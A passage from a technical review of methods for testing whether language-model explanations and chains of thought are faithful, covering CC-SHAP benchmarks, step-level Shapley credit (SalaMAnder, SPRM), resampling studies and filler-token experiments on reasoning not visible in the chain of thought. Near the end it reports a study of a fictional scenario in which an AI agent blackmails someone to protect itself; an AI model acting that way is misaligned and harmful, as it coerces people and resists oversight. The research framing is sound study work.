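| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.46 |
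| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

CC-SHAP has the highest average, but only because of its score for Gemma on the analogy task. Outside that task, it ranges from 0.47 to 0.60, so it picked the matching explanation at best slightly more often than chance. Paraphrasing scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, significantly in five. The paper's abstract names the replacement with dots (Filler Tokens) as the best measure overall, but that measure's average over the two models is below that of random scores.

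Counterfactual Edits, the earlier test that agreed most often with CC-SHAP, scored 0.000 everywhere. It returns only a pass or a fail, and it usually gives both explanations in a pair the same verdict, which doesn't count as a success. If a coin toss decided the verdict for each explanation, a pass-or-fail test would score 0.25, so the baseline of 0.5 is too strict for such tests. When Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the answer's probability moved instead of whether the answer changed, the score for the test that cuts the reasoning short rose from 0.03 to 0.75 on Qwen's fact-checking questions.

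### Whether the edits are a fair test

The design assumes that the edits work. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogy task. The label "faithful" is therefore unreliable on the analogy task, and the scores of 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen are weak evidence about CC-SHAP.

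An edit can also succeed without affecting the answer. The facts supplied with the Genghis Khan question include an estimate that one man in 200 carries DNA traceable to him. A model could answer yes from that estimate alone, and an explanation based on seven children would then be unfaithful even though the edit had succeeded. Since the answer is the same under both edits, it can't show whether the model used the edited fact. A stricter design would keep only questions where a further change to that fact, such as giving Genghis Khan one child, changed the answer to no.

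The researchers kept the statement of the new fact fixed in the prompt while they scored the explanations, so CC-SHAP could not credit its words. "Seven" in the statement may be the main reason for "seven" in the explanation, but CC-SHAP measures only the contributions of the question's words, which could be much the same whether the explanation mentions seven children or eleven. Changing the model's weights instead would not help, because scores for input words can't credit a fact stored in the weights either. The two explanations may also differ in only one or two words, and CC-SHAP gives every output token equal weight. We should therefore expect a result near 0.5 if CC-SHAP measures which inputs matter and not which facts the model treats as true.

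Zaman and Srivastava repeated the Qwen tests with MEMIT, an editing method that changes the model's weights, and separately with explanations that the model wrote itself. These are the results for fact-checking.

| Measure | Main test | Edited weights | Model's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
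| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The two best scores in the main test fall to chance under either change, so they are weak evidence of how these measures would perform in practice. Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task. That figure includes two pass-or-fail measures that score almost zero under both methods, and the correlation among the other six is −0.37.

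The model's own explanations are more realistic, but on the analogy and counting tasks they often failed to mention the edited fact, which makes the labels less certain. Prewritten explanations have reliable wording but may be texts the model would never produce. Neither version is conclusive alone, so it is more informative that post-hoc CC-SHAP stays close to 0.55 on fact-checking in all three settings.

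### Newer tests that change the reasoning

Several later studies use interventions instead of comparing credits. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has a model write an intermediate result from which its decision should follow. The decision may agree with that result because the model used it, or because the model reached the same decision directly from the question. To distinguish these cases, the paper also changes the intermediate result and checks whether the decision changes to match, which CC-SHAP does not do.

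Text edits have their own weakness, because a model may copy an altered step into its answer even if its own version of the step would not have affected the answer. *Activation patching* avoids this by saving the network's internal numbers from one run and inserting them into another. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* recommends it partly because it doesn't feed the model unfamiliar text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared both approaches on simple lookup problems with small Qwen3 models. About three quarters of the stated steps affected the answer under patching. Text editing gave a higher figure in every condition, with the largest gap on the easiest problems.

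Biasing Features and similar tests add a hint to the question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and they advise against relying on such tests alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether a model's explanations help another model predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model in the study, correcting between 11% and 36.5% of the predictions that had been wrong without them. An explanation can pass this test without describing the model's internal process, so the result doesn't contradict weak scores on other tests.

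### Which conclusions held

In the PSCB, explanations of correct answers were about as consistent as those of wrong answers, whichever way credits were compared. Across the four datasets and two models, the average difference never exceeded 0.010 in cosine similarity or 0.011 in rank correlation, and its direction varied. A high consistency score is therefore no reason to trust an answer. This test used LIME credits, so the finding may not hold for other attribution methods.

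General claims about how consistent models are did not hold across studies. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a CC-SHAP score of 0.946 for Llama 3 8B's chains of thought on ECQA. In the PSCB, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.08 on the same dataset. The studies differ in the type of explanation, the attribution method and the way they combine output tokens. Template tokens, which the PSCB excludes, could also contribute to the gap.

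CC-SHAP and the Biasing Features test ranked models similarly on some datasets but not on others. Wang and colleagues also ran the Biasing Features test on the same six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.89 on eSNLI, where models judge whether one statement follows from another, and 0.94 on a set of health claims, but −0.43 on ECQA. On ECQA, Llama 3 8B had the highest CC-SHAP score but the lowest Biasing Features pass rate, 62%, while Qwen2.5-7B had a CC-SHAP score of 0.04 and a pass rate of 87%.

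Wang and colleagues focused mainly on *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They found that it reduced faithfulness modestly on average, but the size of the loss can depend heavily on the measure. With one 4-bit method, the CC-SHAP score of Llama 3 70B on eSNLI fell from 0.74 to 0.28, while its pass rate on the biasing test fell only from 87% to 83%.

Some of these disagreements arise because the criteria measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are *sufficiency*, which measures how well the highlighted text alone preserves the prediction, and *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much deleting that text damages it. Suppose sentences A and B state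 the same fact, and C adds a detail. The probability of the answer is 0.9 with C and at least one of A and B, 0.8 without C, and 0.5 with C alone. Highlighting A is better for sufficiency, because A alone gives 0.8 and C alone gives 0.5, but highlighting C is better for comprehensiveness, because deleting C lowers the probability to 0.8 and deleting A changes nothing.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish such choices from errors in measuring something already defined. Choosing between cosine similarity and rank correlation is one such choice. An analyst might use cosine similarity to check whether an explanation depends on the word that decided the answer, or rank correlation to compare the order of all the words. Noise in LIME's credits is an error under either measure, and more samples would reduce it.

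The clearest pattern Parcalabescu and Frank found is that chat models give more self-consistent explanations than their base versions. This has not been tested with other measures, because neither the PSCB nor the study with edited models compares base models with chat models.

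## Valuing the steps of a chain of thought: SalaMAnder and SPRM

CC-SHAP compares a chain of thought with an answer, but it can't show which reasoning step led to that answer. To find out, an analyst has to treat the steps as units. Each step is a sentence or calculation that the model wrote with the earlier steps as input.

Suppose a kitchen has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. To work out how many it has now, a model writes "23 − 20 = 3" and then "3 + 6 = 9". Deleting the first step leaves an addition with an unexplained 3, which the model would be very unlikely to write. The addition also contains the deleted step's result, so the answer will probably still be 9. Leave-one-out therefore gives the subtraction almost no credit, even though the model relied on it to write the addition.

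Gao (2023), in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, made an early attempt to apply Shapley values to chains of thought by replacing numbers with underscores. Gao chose Shapley values partly because a model may rely on several copies of the same number, and leave-one-out misses this redundancy. In a separate test, Gao took GPT-4's correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, changed one number in each, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time. One reader of the post suggested that the model might treat the changed number as a typo and continue with the number it would have predicted. A small effect from such an edit therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the original number.

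### Expressions in worked examples

*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for mathematical expressions, such as "6/3 = 2", in solved examples that the analyst places in the prompt before a new question. The other words of each example stay in every version of the prompt. SalaMAnder assigns no credit to the chain of thought that the model then writes for the new question.

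The published value function is

$$v(S)=\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log p(y_\ell\mid S)\Bigr)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is correct}]$$

where the y's are the L tokens of the model's result with the expressions in S present. The last factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log-probabilities are negative, so as printed, a correct answer with an average of −0.1 scores −0.1, while a wrong answer scores 0. An expression that turned a wrong answer into a right one would lower the score. The published results point the other way, so the software probably uses a positive measure of confidence.

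To estimate an expression's credit, SalaMAnder draws up to m coalitions of each size and scores each coalition with and without the expression. It averages the differences within each size and then across sizes, so every size has equal weight, as in the Shapley formula. Estimating credits for all n expressions takes at most 2mn² evaluations, and the software stores every score for reuse. The saving from sampling matters only for longer prompts. Seven expressions have 128 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. Sixteen expressions have 65,536 coalitions, but sampling with m = 10 takes at most 5,120 evaluations.

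Xin and colleagues then average each expression's credit over several test problems and count the positive averages. They call this count CoSP (Cardinality of Shapley Positives):

$$\text{CoSP}=\#\{i:\bar\phi_i>0\}-\lambda\,\#\{i:\bar\phi_i\le 0\}$$

CoSP-0 sets λ to 0 and CoSP-1 sets it to 1. An example with four helpful expressions and one unhelpful expression scores 4 under CoSP-0 and 3 under CoSP-1.

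The experiments tested three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, all since outperformed by newer ones, on five sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MathQA, AQUA, MultiArith and SVAMP. Each prompt contained one, two or four solved examples. The table gives the correlation between each of four measures and the model's accuracy, averaged over these settings.

| Model | CoSP-0 | CoSP-1 | Sum of Shapley values | Number of expressions |
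|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

CoSP-0 has the highest average correlation for every model, but the correlations range from −0.63 to 0.82. The settings with two and four examples compare only 14 and 13 prompts, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 and 0.55, respectively, to be statistically significant. CoSP-0 also tends to rise with the number of expressions, and on GSM8K with one example, that number alone predicted the accuracy of both Llama models about as well (0.76 and 0.71, compared with 0.76 and 0.70 for CoSP-0).

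The weak result for the sum is less surprising given the efficiency property, by which the sum equals the score with all expressions minus the score with none. The sum can be small because an example's remaining words already work well on their own.

In a further test on GSM8K, Xin and colleagues altered either the most or the least helpful expression in an example by removing it, replacing it with "...", or introducing an error into its result or operands. Accuracy was nearly always higher when they altered the least helpful expression, which supports the credits. But several of these changes lowered accuracy only slightly, whichever expression they affected. A worked example can apparently help a model even if some of its calculations are wrong or missing.

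### Credit in the written order

SPRM (Shapley-inspired Process Reward Model) is a *process reward model*, which means it scores each step of a solution that a model wrote. Developers use such scores to train a model or to choose among several solutions. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPRM* that reasoning steps can't be exchanged freely, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

The argument needs some care, because deletion methods don't shuffle the text. They restore the steps in different orders, but each step returns to its original place. However, free ordering does require a value for step 3 without steps 1 and 2, which means scoring a solution with gaps. If the steps may return only in the order in which the model wrote them, every coalition is a beginning of the actual solution. Writing Pₜ for the first t steps, Bao and colleagues prove that the credit of step t is then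 the change in value when the model appends it:

$$\phi_t=v(P_t)-v(P_{t-1})$$

Suppose the kitchen question also asks what the apples are worth at $2 each, so the solution has a third step, "9 × 2 = 18". Assume the reasoning succeeds (v = 1) if all three steps are present and fails (v = 0) otherwise.

| Permitted orders | 23 − 20 = 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
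| Written order only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the steps can be added back in any order, the last one added completes the solution. Each step is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. In the written order, the multiplication is always last, so it gets all the credit. The credit adds up to 1 in both cases, but only the equal split satisfies symmetry.

The equal division measures how much the result depends on each step when any of the others might be missing. It suits someone who wants to shorten the solution, because it shows that all three steps are indispensable. Deleting the first two steps because they have zeros in the second row would ruin the solution. Valuing the steps in their written order shows when the solution's value changed, given the steps already written. This is more useful for finding a mistake, since a wrong second step would lower the value at that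 point.

Free ordering and the written order also assign different values to repeated work. If the model calculates the same result twice and either calculation is enough, free ordering gives each calculation 1/2, while the written order gives the first 1 and the second 0.

How a prefix's value is defined matters as much as the order. In the table, the value is whether the prefix's steps are enough on their own. An analyst could instead let the model continue from each prefix and measure how often it succeeds. If the success rate is 0.5 before any steps, 0.9 after the first step, 0.95 after the second and 1 after the third, the steps' credits are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. This moves most of the credit from the last step to the first, because a model that starts correctly can usually write the rest itself.

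### How SPRM assigns its credits

SPRM doesn't use the written-order formula to compute its own credits. Bao and colleagues point out that when a step changes the value only slightly, a small error in the estimate for either prefix can reverse the sign of the step's credit.

Instead, they convert the question and each step into embeddings and train a small network to predict from these embeddings whether the final answer was right. They apply Integrated Gradients to this network, with a semantically empty embedding as the baseline. This is closer to free ordering than to the written order, because all the steps move from the baseline to their actual embeddings at the same time. If the network represented the three-step example as the product x₁x₂x₃, each step would again get 1/3.

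Two further scores make the labels more stable. The first is computed by replacing a step's embedding with the empty one and adding evidence of positive interactions with nearby earlier steps. If its sign differs from that of the gradient credit, the label is discarded. The second compares the success rate of other solutions that contain similar steps with the overall average. The signs of the credits then serve as labels for training Qwen3-4B to score steps.

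SPRM's credits describe what the small network has learned about success. Bao and colleagues never remove a step from a solution and rerun the model that wrote it, so the credits don't show which steps that model needed.

They evaluated the result on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score combines performance on solutions with errors and solutions without them.

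| Source of the training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Differences between prefix values | 35.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, without the question as a unit | 36.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, with the question as a unit | 50.2 |
| The same, after discarding labels with conflicting signs | 55.4 |
| The same, plus the score from similar steps | 60.0 |

Prefix differences score low because they are hard to estimate, not because the written order is a poor basis for credit. Nearly all of the gain from Integrated Gradients depends on letting the question receive credit too. Otherwise, the first step is credited with whatever the network predicts from the question alone.

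The full SPRM did better than every other open process reward model in the comparison, including one trained on human labels (55.0). GPT-4o, as a judge, scored 61.9, and o1-mini scored 87.9. Bao and colleagues also retrained SPRM on code and used it to pick one of 32 candidate programs for each of 134 problems. It picked a working program for 52.1% of the problems, compared with 48.6% for a similar model trained with the final outcome as the label for every step, a difference of about five problems.

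### Deleting a step or resampling from it

Deletion keeps the later steps unchanged and rescores them, as in AttriCoT, which Wei and colleagues use for a single chain of reasoning. Resampling discards the later steps and has the model write new ones, which can reflect the change.

Deletion and resampling may both give low credit to the subtraction in the kitchen example, but for different reasons. After deletion, the addition still contains the 3, while after resampling, the model will probably work out again that three apples are left.

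Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They generated 100 continuations from the start of every sentence in these solutions. A sentence's importance is the KL divergence between two distributions of final answers, one from continuations that begin with a different idea and one from continuations that keep the sentence.

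They compared resampling with *forced answering*, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations shifted the forced answers most, whereas plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to backtrack, had the most influence under resampling. The answer may depend on a calculation that the model was bound to make once it had chosen its plan.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked toward the answer 20, and its chance of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

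Bogdan and colleagues also used a method that, unlike forced answering, is close to deleting a sentence. They blocked all attention to the sentence and left the rest of the solution fixed. The resulting effects on later sentences correlated only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some arises because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects through the sentences in between.

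In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) use resampling to compute what is in effect the written-order credit. They generate 50 continuations from each prefix and estimate how often these reach the original final answer. A step's credit is the change in this estimate when the step is added to the prefix. In one solution, two steps began almost identically, with "Alternatively, maybe", but the first had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the estimate from about 52% to 94%.

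Such steps are rare. For Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set changed the estimate by more than ten percentage points. The other steps weren't necessarily useless. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and would reach the right result from any point. Every intermediate calculation may be logically necessary and still get zero credit, because the model was certain to produce it or an equivalent.

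Deleting steps gives different results. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed steps one at a time as long as the rest still led five reasoning models to the right answer. They used only problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning, and they first cut each solution off at the point where it was already sufficient. When gradients determined the order of removal, 18% to 31% of the steps remained. Random removal left almost as few, 22% to 33%. A solution may therefore contain several small sets of steps that would each be enough, so a step outside one set isn't necessarily irrelevant. In a small test, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupted individual steps in solutions to ten questions and regenerated the rest. Many of the solutions could recover, which also suggests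 redundancy.

Resampling a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express it again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore resamples until the idea stays out of the whole continuation. The paper applies this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail someone to protect itself. Under ordinary resampling, all types of sentences looked about equally important. When the idea was removed completely, plans for blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision.

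The second finding is more informative than the first, because a high score for plans is partly built into the measure. A continuation that contains nothing like a plan to send a threatening email is unlikely to end with the agent sending one. No such link exists for self-preservation, since the agent can blackmail someone without mentioning its survival.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts changed the decision little on average, while sentences the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. This supports the worry about text that a model wouldn't have written, because the model may ignore or quickly correct it.

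### Text that helps without stating anything relevant

Any method that credits visible steps must also account for the extra computation that text makes possible. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results, so a longer text lets the model do more computation regardless of what the words mean.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this with *filler tokens*, a sequence that is the same for every question. They gave 13 models ten solved examples, prevented them from writing out reasoning, and in one condition placed the numbers from 1 to 100 before each answer. The table shows accuracy with and without this filler for four of the models.

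| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

If an analyst treated all the filler in the prompt as a single unit and used accuracy as the score, the filler's Shapley value for Claude Opus 4.5 on multiplication would be ten percentage points. That value would correctly measure the filler's effect, even though counting to 100 contains no information about the product of two numbers.

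A step in ordinary reasoning could receive credit in the same way. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with its full reasoning, 60% with one step deleted, and 75% with filler of equal length in its place. Deletion gives the step a credit of 20 percentage points, but only 5 of them depend on its content. Resampling has less of this problem because it replaces the original step with another sentence, which also gives the model room to compute.

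A filler control would need several kinds of filler, because the kind affects accuracy. Lists of animals or colours caused Qwen3.5-397B to stop using the answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication fell from around 90% to almost zero. The gains from filler were also small compared with those from written reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues didn't test ordinary reasoning text as filler.

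A gain also does not prove that the model used the filler to work on the question. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the filler tokens had no access to the question. The filler must have helped there in some other way, perhaps by changing the positions of the later tokens or how the model distributed its attention.
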